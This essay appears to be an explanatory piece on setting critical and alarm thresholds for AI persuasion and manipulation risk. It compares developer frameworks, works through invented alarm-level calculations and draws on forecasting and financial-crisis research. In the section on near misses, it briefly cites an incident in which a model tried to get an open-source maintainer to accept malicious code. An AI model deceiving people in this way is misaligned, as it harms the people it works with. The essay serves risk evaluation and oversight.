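change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part represents learning at rate α, which slows as people delegate more and practise less. The small number ε allows for relearning from almost nothing. The second part represents forgetting at rate β, which speeds up as people delegate more. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. Losing skill therefore widens the gap between people and AI, which leads to more delegation and further loss of skill.

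In simulations, average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 when K was 0.85 and to 0.16 when K was 0.90. The fall was steepest near 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. To place real systems on this scale, they divided AI scores by expert scores on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. The ratio was 0.86 for GPT‑4 in 2023 and 0.94 for GPT‑4o a year later.

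The threshold of about 0.85 is less precise than it looks. It moved between 0.82 and 0.92 when the researchers varied the rates of learning and forgetting, the social pressure and the range of tasks that AI can do. GPT‑4 is above the threshold under some of these assumptions and below it under others. Its own score also varies, since a less favourable estimate of its bar exam result is enough to lower it to 0.83. The threshold also depends on the type of simulation. In the equations alone, a fully skilled society remains stable until K reaches 1. The sharp drop near 0.85 appears only when the researchers simulate individual people and add chance.

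The model fits mathematics scores from 15 countries well. But those scores change gradually, so they can't confirm that a sudden collapse exists. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model.

Their model does not cover persuasion. Someone could build a similar one in which people check claims less often as they come to trust AI, and gradually lose the ability to check, but it would depend on rates that nobody has measured. The invented team therefore takes no number from this approach. The approach still gives a reason for caution, because a society close to a tipping point might look healthy until shortly before the damage began.

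### Expert judgment

A team can also ask people who know about election campaigns, fraud, platforms and AI where they would set the critical level. This assumes that they can weigh evidence no formula includes and that their individual errors partly cancel out. Each of the other methods also requires judgment, because someone has to choose the professionals, the baseline, the probabilities and the rates.

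Experts usually become reliable through feedback, as weather forecasters do when they find out the next day whether it rained. Nobody has yet seen an AI system reach the critical level for influence, so nobody can know which experts are good at locating it. A company that chooses its own panel could also choose people who share its view, perhaps without meaning to.

Suppose five experts put the critical level at 65, 75, 80, 85 and 95. The median is 80, but the range is 30 points. The expert who answered 65 may have been thinking of a close local race, and the one who answered 95 of a national campaign. The median would then combine answers to different questions. It is better to agree on a scenario first, ask each expert separately and publish the whole range.

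The invented team has a line at 50 from parity and lines at 80 from both the tolerable risk and the experts. It adopts 80 as the critical level for the rest of the example. The agreement at 80 is weaker support than it seems, because both lines depend on expert estimates and may share the same mistakes.

### Google's level for harmful manipulation

Google bases its critical level for influence mainly on added harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the level, and version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, keeps it but labels it "exploratory".

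To meet the definition, the model's manipulative abilities must be enough to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially", so a few successes would not count, nor would a change of opinion without a change in behaviour. The change must happen in "identified high stakes contexts", which presumably excludes decisions such as giving away a few pence of a bonus. It must also happen over the course of interactions with the model. Read literally, this excludes articles and posts that people read without talking to the AI, such as the ones the Iranian operators placed in existing outlets. Finally, the result must be additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

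These conditions show what kind of harm Google has in mind, but a tester can't tell from them when a model has reached the level. The framework contains no figure for a substantial change, no list of the high-stakes contexts and no definition of severe harm.

Google turns the definition into a decision in four steps:

1. Before the first external release of a new model, it runs early-warning evaluations, which are tests built around particular ways in which the model could cause severe harm. Testers try to give the model the kinds of tools and extra computing that later users might add. Subsequent versions need a new assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable.
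2. It compares the model with its alert threshold. This can draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test scores. It is meant to go off when a model could reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
3. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts where needed, and prepares a response.
4. The response usually centres on safeguards. But if the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, Google may change the alert threshold instead.

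There is a good case for allowing the fourth step, even though it can look like changing the rules after the fact. Some alerts, like the one for Gemini 3 Pro's cyber results, are false alarms. If a threshold is so low that every later model will cross it, further alerts provide no information, and the company needs a new threshold that distinguishes between those models.

The argument against moving the threshold is that the company doing so wants to release the model and has already seen its score. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance to prevent this. A reasonable compromise would be to let the threshold move only for future models, publish the old and new values with the reasons, and give the decision to people who are not responsible for the release. Google's framework does not require any of these steps.

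The baseline also changes when Google decides whether to release a model that has reached the critical level. The definition of that level compares the model with a world without generative AI, but in the release decision Google may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. This is sensible in a single case, because holding back one model achieves little if people can use another. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

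In April 2026 Google also added "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI research, and the risk that a model acts against its developers' wishes, but not manipulation. Google recommends only moderate security for a model that reaches the manipulation level because it expects the harm to develop more slowly than in other areas and thinks society could defend itself. The same reasoning may partly explain why manipulation has no tracked level. It may hold for propaganda, but a manipulated person can lose their savings in an afternoon.

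### OpenAI's persuasion category

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated a model low risk for persuasion if its writing was less effective than a typical human-written article, and medium risk if it reached parity. High risk meant matching someone who can change opinion across a whole country, such as a leading political operative. Critical risk meant being able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

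The first two levels were easy to test, as the study of GPT‑4o showed, but the third was much harder. Unlike a debater, a leading operative also chooses audiences, recruits allies and waits for the right moment, which a short text conversation doesn't measure. Two teams with the same debating results could therefore disagree about whether the AI had reached the high level.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework. Under new criteria, the framework would cover only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not simply an old danger in a new form) and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems required solutions from society as a whole.

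Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, criticise OpenAI for not explaining why the categories it left out fail these criteria. Persuasion is measurable, as dozens of trials have shown, but it may have failed other criteria because propaganda is old, it usually works slowly, and people can often correct a false belief. Severity probably counted against it as well. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A campaign that changed the result of an election might cause neither, but many people would still call it severe, and it might be impossible to undo.

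The best argument for OpenAI's decision is that laboratory persuasion scores have so far been a poor guide to real-world harm, so they are a weak reason to hold back a release. But usage rules and investigations mostly take effect once people are using a model. Removing the category ended a public commitment to test for persuasion before release and act on the result.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

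European rules have partly restored such a commitment. The AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as posing systemic risk, and their developers must assess and reduce that risk. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Every signatory to the code's safety chapter must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI signed the code, so it must assess manipulation under the European rules even though its own Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion.

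The code's description of the risk is broader than Google's. It covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This could include an AI that deceived a single central banker, or a large number of articles whose readers never talked to the model.

The code does not set a critical level for manipulation. Developers must define their own measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on capabilities, and explain why the risk is acceptable. This is probably wise while the science is so new, but it allows two companies to follow the code with very different critical levels. A regulator comparing them will need to know which of the five arguments each company used.

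### Shanghai's yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory set a numerical threshold for persuasion. Its framework has a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, developers should suspend work or release. In the laboratory's 2025 study, 8,913 people each discussed three topics, such as nuclear energy or a ban on disposable plastic, with AI models that tried to change their views. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after each conversation, which counted as a success if the rating moved at all in the intended direction.

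The laboratory put the yellow line at a success rate of 60 per cent. The models' rates with people ranged from 41.1 to 63.1 per cent, and only Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded the yellow line. The laboratory could not test the red line, which concerns persuasion on a mass scale, because its participants had only short, single sessions with the models.

This measure gives a move from 2 to 3 the same credit as a move from 2 to 9. It also doesn't subtract a control group's results. Someone who first answers 1 can only stay there or move up, so careless answering alone would produce some successes. A more basic problem is that the laboratory gives no argument linking 60 per cent to harm. The threshold is just below the best score in the study, which suggests that it reflects the models available in 2025 more than any danger.

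*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update of the same study, reports success rates of 82 to 99 per cent for ten newer models. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier 63 per cent, because the newer models were persuading another AI and the earlier figure came from persuading people. When the laboratory ran the AI test in 2025, the rates ranged from 49 to 94 per cent.

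A model's success at persuading an AI poorly predicts its success at persuading people. In the 2025 tests, GPT‑4o had the second-lowest success rate with people, 43.5 per cent, but the second-highest with an AI, 89.5 per cent. For o4-mini the two rates were almost the same, at 54.3 and 54.7 per cent. No simple correction could convert one scale into the other. The results also depend on which AI is the target. Liu and colleagues trained two models to resist persuasion, which reduced the average change in their opinions by 62 and 49 per cent. Using such a model as the target would lower every persuader's score without making any of them less capable.

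All ten newer models are far above 60 per cent, so a line there would not separate any of them. Moving it to 95 per cent would separate them, but not in a useful way:

| Model persuading another AI | Success rate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 5.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 4.87 |
| Qwen3-Max | 95.5% | 3.25 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 90.7% | 4.37 |
| GPT‑5.2 | 82.6% | 2.69 |
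| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 82.2% | 3.64 |

Qwen3-Max would be above the new line and Seed-OSS-36B below it, although Seed-OSS-36B changed opinions by over a point more on average. Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate of the ten models here but the highest, 94.4 per cent, in a second test about voting on ballot proposals. The average change would be a better basis for a line because it has more room to distinguish strong models. Using it would solve the saturation problem, but the laboratory would still need tests with people and a reason to think a particular change was dangerous.

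### Thresholds without numbers

Most developers have the opposite problem, because they describe harm without giving a number. In a review from SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, from 0 to 100 per cent. Eight of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less on quantitative thresholds, meaning they barely mentioned the subject or left it out. A typical framework refers to "meaningful uplift" (help that makes a real difference to an attacker) without explaining how much help is meaningful.

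The companies did even worse on tolerable risk, where all 12 scored below 25 per cent and none combined a severity with a probability. xAI came closest for misuse, with a limit of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but it gave no probability for such an event. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four areas of risk that the reviewers looked for, including harmful manipulation, but it scored only 10 per cent for describing what it would tolerate because it had not defined severe harm. Version 3.1, published after the review, also leaves the term undefined. Meta gave more detail, and one of the outcomes it wants to prevent is widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams. This is a harm from influence, although Meta lists it under cybersecurity.

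The reviewers checked whether companies had made a commitment in writing, without assessing its quality or what the companies do in practice. A company could therefore raise its score by adding an arbitrary number, which may mean as little as Shanghai's 60 per cent.

One clear advantage of numerical thresholds is that outsiders can see when a company fails to respect them. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published the following month, omitted them. If the draft had referred only to "meaningful uplift", nobody outside the company could have known that Grok 4 had exceeded it.

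A developer can get this advantage without overstating its certainty by publishing a provisional number and the reasoning behind it. The invented team might write that it set its critical level at 80 by assuming five serious attempts a year and a limit of 1 added percentage point, and that it will lower the level to 70 if the number of attempts doubles. An outsider who disagreed could then challenge a particular assumption, and would know in advance which new evidence should change the level.

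## Weighing false alarms against missed alarms

With the critical level at 80, the invented team still has to choose an alarm level below it. Lowering the alarm level catches more of the dangerous systems (those at or above the critical level) but also causes more false alarms, because a score is an imperfect guide to what a system can do.

Two rates describe how well an alarm level works. The detection rate is the share of dangerous systems that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other systems that do. An alarm level of 0 would make both rates 100 per cent, and a level too high for any system to reach would make both zero. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every level in between gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

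An alarm that went off at random would produce a straight diagonal line, because it would flag dangerous and weaker systems at the same rate. The further the curve rises above that diagonal, the better the test separates the two. Changing the alarm level only moves the team to a different point on the same curve. To raise the whole curve, the team needs a better test, such as one that uses stronger elicitation or combines several indicators.

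### A hundred evaluations

Suppose the team expects to run 100 evaluations over several years, 5 of them on dangerous systems. That share, 5 per cent, is the base rate. The team is considering two alarm levels. The low one has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. For the high one, the rates are 60 per cent and 2 per cent. The expected results are averages, so they include fractions of a system:

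| Invented example, per 100 evaluations | Low alarm level | High alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems caught | 4.5 | 3 |
| Dangerous systems missed | 0.5 | 2 |
| Other systems wrongly flagged | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Total alarms | 14 | 4.9 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 32% | 61% |

The low level has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, so it flags a tenth of the weaker systems, but about two-thirds of its alarms are false. Weaker systems outnumber dangerous ones by 95 to 5, so a tenth of the weaker systems is more than nine-tenths of the dangerous ones. Research on warnings often uses "false alarm rate" for the share of warnings that turn out false, which here would be 68 per cent instead of 10.

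An alarm's reliability depends on the base rate as well as on the test. If 1 of the 100 systems were dangerous, about 8 per cent of the low level's alarms would be correct, compared with 69 per cent if 20 were dangerous. A developer that began testing every minor update as well as its strongest new models would probably get a larger share of false alarms.

The high level's detection rate of 60 per cent may look too low for an index with a standard error of 4 points. Through chance alone, a system whose true score is exactly 80 would score below an alarm level of 70 less than 1 per cent of the time. Weak elicitation, or a dangerous ability that the index leaves out, could cause a missed alarm far more often.

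### The cost-loss rule

Neither alarm level is better in itself, because the choice depends on how much each kind of error costs. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this. Let C be the cost of acting on a warning and L the loss that acting prevents. If the probability of harm is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, while acting costs C whatever happens. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

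p > C ÷ L

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Responding to a warning costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour. A wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each causes a loss of $600. C/L is therefore 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the probability of a wolf is above 10 per cent. The village would be better off responding even if up to 90 per cent of his warnings were false.

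Different people can reasonably respond to the same forecast in different ways, which is one of the subjects of Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*. For example, a 20 per cent chance of frost may justify covering tomatoes but not closing a road.

In the invented example, let every alarm cost 1, whether or not it is correct, and every missed system cost 20:

low level: 14 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 24

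high level: 4.9 × 1 + 2 × 20 = 44.9

The low level gives a much smaller total loss. If the loss L from a missed system is only 5, the totals are 16.5 for the low level and 14.9 for the high one, so the high level becomes the better choice. The totals are equal when L is about 6.1.

The rule also explains why the choice reverses there. Moving from the high level to the low one adds 9.1 alarms, of which 1.5, or about 16 per cent, are correct. The extra alarms are therefore worth having when L is 20 and C/L is 5 per cent, but not when L is 5 and C/L is 20 per cent. Someone who looked only at the overall figure of 32 per cent would choose the low level in both cases, which is wrong when L is 5.

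In this calculation, L counts only the harm that acting would prevent. If a dangerous system would do 40 units of damage and safeguards would stop half of it, L is 20. The calculation somewhat overstates the drawbacks of a low alarm level because it treats every false alarm as a waste. A warning about a system just below the critical level may still give people useful time to prepare for its successor.

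### Thresholds from past financial crises

Economists have tried to choose alarm levels using far more data than anyone has for AI influence. In the 1990s, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed the signals approach in *Leading indicators of currency crises*. It monitors several economic indicators, each with its own threshold. When an indicator crosses its threshold, that signals that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months.

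Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, describe how the method sets its thresholds:

1. Define a crisis. The definition combines falls in the exchange rate and in foreign reserves, and counts a month as a crisis when the total is more than three standard deviations above its average.
2. Express each threshold as a percentile of a country's own record. With a threshold of 80, for instance, credit growth gives a signal when it is in the highest fifth of that country's figures.
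3. Try different percentiles on past data, and keep the one with the lowest ratio of false-alarm rate to detection rate.
4. Combine the indicators, giving more weight to those with lower ratios, and count how often a crisis followed each combined score. This turns the score into a probability.

Berg and Pattillo repeated these steps for 23 countries, with data from 1970 to April 1995. The best indicator was how far the real exchange rate had moved from its trend. Its ratio was 0.25, so it gave signals four times as often before crises as in quiet periods. Share prices had a ratio of 1.59, so they gave signals about 1.6 times as often in quiet periods as before crises.

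Choosing the lowest ratio ignores how much loss the errors cause. In the invented example, the ratio is 0.11 for the low alarm level and 0.03 for the high one. Someone using this method would choose the high level even when L is 20 and that level leads to nearly twice as much loss.

Berg and Pattillo then tested how well the approach would have worked for someone using it before the Asian crisis of 1997. They used 460 later observations, 122 of which fell in the 24 months before a crisis. With the alarm set at an estimated probability of 25 per cent, the method caught 31 of those 122 and wrongly flagged 52 of the other 338. With the alarm set at 50 per cent, it caught 5 and wrongly flagged 1. Throughout 1996, the estimated risk stayed below 17 per cent for Thailand and Indonesia, which were about to have severe crises. The estimates for Brazil and the Philippines, which were not in crisis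 at the time, were above 30 per cent.

These forecasts were still better than guessing. A crisis followed 37 per cent of the alarms at the 25 per cent level, compared with 24 per cent of the observations without an alarm. But if each missed observation did more than about four times as much harm as acting on an alarm, acting all the time in every country would have done less harm than acting only on these alarms.

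The two other models that Berg and Pattillo tested did worse. One had explained 69 per cent of the variation in how hard the Mexican crisis of 1994 hit 20 other countries. The best version of it that they tried explained only 5 per cent of the variation in countries' rankings in 1997. With few crises and many possible indicators, researchers can easily find a formula that fits the past by luck.

Later evidence is mixed. The International Monetary Fund began tracking several such models in 1999. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, report that one of them did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' scores, while two private-sector models generally did poorly. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, examined more than sixty possible causes and could not link most of the commonly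 suspected ones to which countries the crisis hit.

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) reports the most encouraging results, from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. When credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over three years, the probability of a crisis in the next three years was about 40 per cent, against 7 per cent in normal times. The results were similar when the cutoffs were set using only earlier data, and when the analysis ended before 2008. The paper concludes that never acting on such warnings makes sense only if false alarms are extremely costly compared with missed crises.

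Their data also show how much the number of false alarms depends on the time allowed between a warning and a crisis. The United States entered the danger zone in 2002, five years before its crisis began. With a three-year window, that first warning counts as a false alarm, though it may have been the most useful one.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021), in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, argue against fitting thresholds to past crises. Fitted thresholds shift whenever new data arrive, so a country's warning can appear or disappear even though its economy hasn't changed. They suggest basing the threshold only on how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm. If it is four times as bad, the alarm should go off when the probability of a crisis reaches 20 per cent. On new data, this method did at least as well as fitted thresholds.

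An influence team could follow this advice without having seen a disaster, because it can choose the probability at which to act by judging only how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed one. But it must also know what probability of danger a score of 70, for example, represents. Sarlin and von Schweinitz's method requires unbiased probabilities, which the economists could estimate from past crises.

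### Setting a level without past cases

Berg and Pattillo's thresholds drew on as many as 70 past currency crises. There are no comparable cases of AI influence yet, and a few would give only a rough estimate of how often an alarm detects dangerous systems. If an alarm had caught three of the first five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent.

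A successful alarm also removes some of the evidence that it was correct. If a developer adds safeguards because of a warning and no harm follows, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous. Berg and Pattillo describe the same difficulty with currency crises, since a government may respond to a signal and avoid the crisis. A partial remedy is to judge past alarms by later, more thorough tests of the same model instead of by whether harm occurs.

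Some thresholds have no test, so nobody can estimate the rate of false alarms or missed alarms. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's framework defined one threshold for automated AI research quite precisely but did not indicate how the company would measure it.

**Expert estimates** can provide a first guess at the base rate, preferably as a range. Suppose the experts think that between 2 and 10 of the 100 systems will be dangerous. If C is 1 and 2 systems are dangerous, the low alarm level results in a smaller total loss when L exceeds 14.1. If 10 are dangerous, L only has to exceed 3.4.

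The team can then use ranges of C and L to check whether the remaining uncertainty matters. If everyone agrees that missing a dangerous system is at least 15 times as bad as an alarm, the low level is the better choice across the experts' whole range. If some people think L is 5 and others 12, the choice depends on the base rate, so the team should focus on that. Agreeing on ranges is much easier than agreeing on exactly how bad a corrupted election would be. The detection and false-alarm rates are also estimates, so the team should vary those too.

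**Near misses** are events that could have caused severe harm but did not. The incident in which a model tried to get an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code is one candidate. The team could run its index on that model and check whether the alarm would have gone off beforehand. A low score would suggest that the index leaves out something important, such as the ability to deceive one well-chosen person. A high score would be weaker evidence that the index works, because many harmless models might score just as high. Known near misses are also a biased sample, because they include only cases that someone noticed and reported.

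Constructed cases offer more control. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies alarms that try to predict when an AI model will gain an ability during training. Measuring false alarms requires training runs in which the ability never appears, and the researchers built some of these deliberately. They choose their alarm rules on one set of runs, allowing false alarms in at most 5 per cent of the runs without the ability. They then fix every setting and test the rules once on fresh runs.

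An influence team could use this design. One group would prepare several versions of a model, some with extra training in persuasion and some with that ability weakened, and measure each version thoroughly. A second group would run the routine tests without knowing which version was which. The share of strong versions that set off the alarm would estimate how often routine tests catch a capable system. This exercise would not show whether severe harm becomes plausible at a score of 80. The team would also have to guard the strong versions carefully.

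### Who bears each error

C and L each combine losses that fall on different people. A false alarm means extra tests for the developer and perhaps months of lost sales. Users who would have benefited from the model also lose out, since the ability to persuade has good uses, such as raising money for charity.

If the response to an alarm is to restrict what a model will write about politics, a false alarm also limits free expression. A tenants' group arguing against a rent rise might lose the only skilled writing help it could afford, while a party with paid speechwriters would hardly notice. Rules against running several personas could affect dissidents who need to hide their identities, as well as people who run fake accounts. These harms are hard to include in C because nobody records what people would have written without the restrictions.

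Missed alarms mostly harm people who had no part in choosing the alarm level, such as voters or fraud victims. Many of them will never know that an AI system was involved, so they are unlikely to complain to its developer.

This gives even careful, honest developers a reason to set the level too high. Suppose a missed system causes society a loss of 20, but the developer bears only a quarter of that, in fines and lost reputation. L is then 5 for the developer, whose total loss is smaller at the high level (14.9) than at the lower one (16.5). For society, the high level results in a total loss of 44.9 instead of 24.

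A public body can err in the other direction. Officials may expect blame for a scandal they failed to prevent, but little for a useful product that arrived a year late. They would then underestimate C and choose too low a level. The best protection against both errors is for whoever sets the level to publish the values of C and L, with a list of whose costs they include. Civil liberties groups could then object, for example, that the list leaves out lawful political speech, and the team could recalculate.

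### Whether people stop listening

The comparison so far assumes that people act on every alarm, but they may stop after many false ones. Nautilus describes the American town of Carnation, where a warning siren had gone off falsely many times. One resident said that if it sounded again, she would probably wait and try to find out whether the danger was real, though she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

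Research on larger numbers of people gives conflicting answers. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to act. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) suggests that worries about complacency may be exaggerated. It used four surveys about tornado warnings in the southeastern United States, with 4,162 responses in total, and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people there took protective action. The paper reports that about 75 per cent of tornado warnings nationally are false, a slightly higher share than at the invented team's low alarm level.

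One explanation is that residents believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. Errors that people don't notice can't reduce their trust. A developer's safety team investigates each alarm itself and would notice every error, so false alarms may reduce its trust more than the tornado results suggest. An election authority's public warning about cloned voices is more like a tornado warning, because most people who hear it will never learn whether it was correct.

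The invented example shows roughly how much trust the low level can lose before the high level becomes the better choice. If L is again 20 and people act on every alarm from the high level, the low level is better as long as they act on at least 73 per cent of its alarms. Below that, the high level is better, even though it misses four times as many dangerous systems.

Roulston and Smith modelled this effect mathematically. In their simplest model, people are more likely to comply when warnings are more often correct. If acting costs little compared with the possible loss, the best threshold is a probability of about 58 per cent, which is far above C/L and close to the 60 per cent that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. However, this result depends on an assumed link between false alarms and compliance, which they say is poorly understood. When dangerous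 events are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the total cost in their model by less than 5 per cent, because near-certain forecasts almost never occur.

It may be better to keep the lower level and be honest about how often its alarms are correct. *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015) reports research finding that people are more likely to trust and follow a bad-weather warning if it includes a probability. The invented team could say that about one in three of its alarms concerns a system at or above the critical level. People told this in advance would have less reason to treat the other two as failures.

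## Allowing for the speed of AI progress

So far, we have compared alarm levels using what each system could do on the day of its test. But a developer may not test again for months, a response takes time to prepare, and stronger models keep arriving in the meantime. The alarm level therefore has to be low enough to allow for progress made before the response is ready.

### The safety buffer

A simple formula subtracts two amounts from the critical level:

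alarm level = critical level − margin for measurement error − growth rate × (time between tests + time to respond)

The invented team set its critical level at 80 for a national election. Suppose a local election authority asks the team for a separate alarm, because a few hundred votes can decide a town council. The team uses the lowest of its five experts' answers, 65, for this local alarm. The rest of the example follows the local alarm.

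The team first calculates a margin for measurement error. The index has a standard error of 4 points, so a system whose true score is 65 will sometimes get 61 or 58. The team wants a 90 per cent chance of catching a system exactly at the critical level. If errors follow a bell curve, 90 per cent of results lie above a point 1.28 standard errors below the true score. The margin is therefore 1.28 × 4, or about 5.1 points.

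The best score on the index has been rising by 12 points a year. The team tests every six months and needs another three months to respond, which makes nine months, so growth takes off 9 points:

65 − 5.1 − 9 = 50.9

The time between tests and the time needed to respond both count because a model may narrowly fail to set off the alarm. Suppose the best model has a true score just under 56 when tested and does not set off the alarm. The best model is just under 62 by the next test, six months later, and just under 65 when the response is complete, three months after that. The team therefore needs to catch any model stronger than 56. With the alarm level at 50.9, a model at 56 has a 90 per cent chance of setting it off.

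If growth doubles to 24 points a year, the last term doubles to 18 and the alarm level falls to 41.9. The same sums for the national election give levels 15 points higher:

| Invented example | Local alarm (critical level 65) | National alarm (critical level 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 12 points a year | 50.9 | 65.9 |
| Growth of 24 points a year | 41.9 | 56.9 |

Models A and B, which both scored 60, set off the local alarm but not the national one. If growth doubled, they would set off both, even though neither model had changed. The local alarm level is also barely above 50, the score of skilled human professionals. Matching professionals was a questionable choice for the critical level, but it is a more reasonable point to start preparing.

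The team can raise the alarm level, and so reduce false alarms, by shortening the wait or measuring more precisely. Testing every three months would cut the allowance for growth from 9 points to 6, giving an alarm level of 53.9. Halving the standard error would reduce the margin to 2.6 points, giving an alarm level of 53.4. Testing more often is the better option here because it needs twice as many participants a year, while halving the error needs four times as many.

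The growth rate of 12 points a year is an estimate. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so if the team calculated the rate from just two tests a year apart, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 23 points a year. Nine quarterly tests over two years would narrow the range to about 8 to 16, provided that growth was steady. The prudent choice is the upper end, which gives an alarm level of 47.9.

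The margin does not cover weak elicitation, so a team that expects users to find better prompts than its testers did should subtract a few more points.

### Jumps between models

The formula assumes that scores rise smoothly, but they can jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many AI benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, a gain of about 4 points in 15 months. Just over nine months later it was 144.6, a gain of more than 14 points. In between, OpenAI had released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An allowance made in June 2024 from the earlier pace would have been only a little over 2 points for those nine months.

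Progress was uneven even after that. OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini had three months earlier, while GPT‑5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT‑5 had two months earlier. Some of this unevenness is measurement error, since the 90 per cent intervals for these models are mostly 3 to 5 points wide, but error can't explain all of the 6-point gain.

An AI product's influence could jump without a new model. In the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI was about 4 points less persuasive when it had to write short messages and reply slowly. A company that removed similar restrictions from its product might gain those 4 points immediately. Testing should therefore happen after major product changes as well as on a regular schedule.

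A developer that tests every model before release, and can hold it back until the response is ready, can worry less about the months between tests. The size of the step from one model to the next matters more, so the developer could replace the growth term with the largest step it considers plausible. If that were 15 points in the invented example, the alarm level would be 44.9. An election authority cannot hold a model back, so it still has to allow for the time between tests.

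Even a generous allowance may be too small. A model that scores 40 might have a successor that scores 70, which would cross the alarm and critical levels at the same time, so the alarm would go off with no lead time.

### The cumulative-sum test

An alarm level of 50.9 is right only while the score grows by about 12 points a year, so the team also needs to notice when that rate changes. A trend alarm is a warning that goes off when a score starts growing faster, regardless of how high the score is.

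The most obvious rule would compare each gain with a fixed limit, but this misses a modest speed-up that lasts. The cumulative-sum test, which factories have long used to notice when a machine starts to drift, adds up the excess over time:

new sum = old sum + gain − expected gain − allowance

If the result is negative, the sum goes back to 0 so that a few slow quarters can't hide a later acceleration. The allowance stops small excesses from adding up to an alarm. Teams often set it to half the change they want to notice.

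The hypothetical team expects the index to rise 3 points a quarter, or 12 a year. It sets the allowance at 1 point, so only quarterly gains above 4 points increase the sum, and the alarm goes off when the sum exceeds 5.

| Quarter (invented) | Gain | Gain minus 4 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

The alarm goes off in the fifth quarter. In the fourth, the sum is exactly 5, which is not above the limit. A rule that required a gain of 8 in one quarter would not have set off the alarm at all.

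Suppose the best score was 20 at the start and is now 46, still below the ordinary alarm level of 50.9. The last three gains amount to about 25 points a year, roughly double the expected rate, which sets off the trend alarm. If the team recalculates with 24 points a year, the ordinary alarm level falls to 41.9, so it had been set too high and the best model is already above the corrected level.

A single gain of 10 would also set off the trend alarm, because it would raise the sum from 0 to 6. The alarm could therefore mean either a one-off jump or a faster trend. The team needs more results to find out which, but it can start preparing in the meantime.

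More seriously, the table treats the gains as exact, although each measured gain has a standard error of about 5.7 points. Even if growth were normal and the sum stood at 0, chance alone would set off this alarm in about one of every seven quarters. Raising the limit from 5 to 12 would cut that to about one in a hundred, but it would delay the alarm from the fifth quarter to the eighth if the gains continued at 6 points a quarter.

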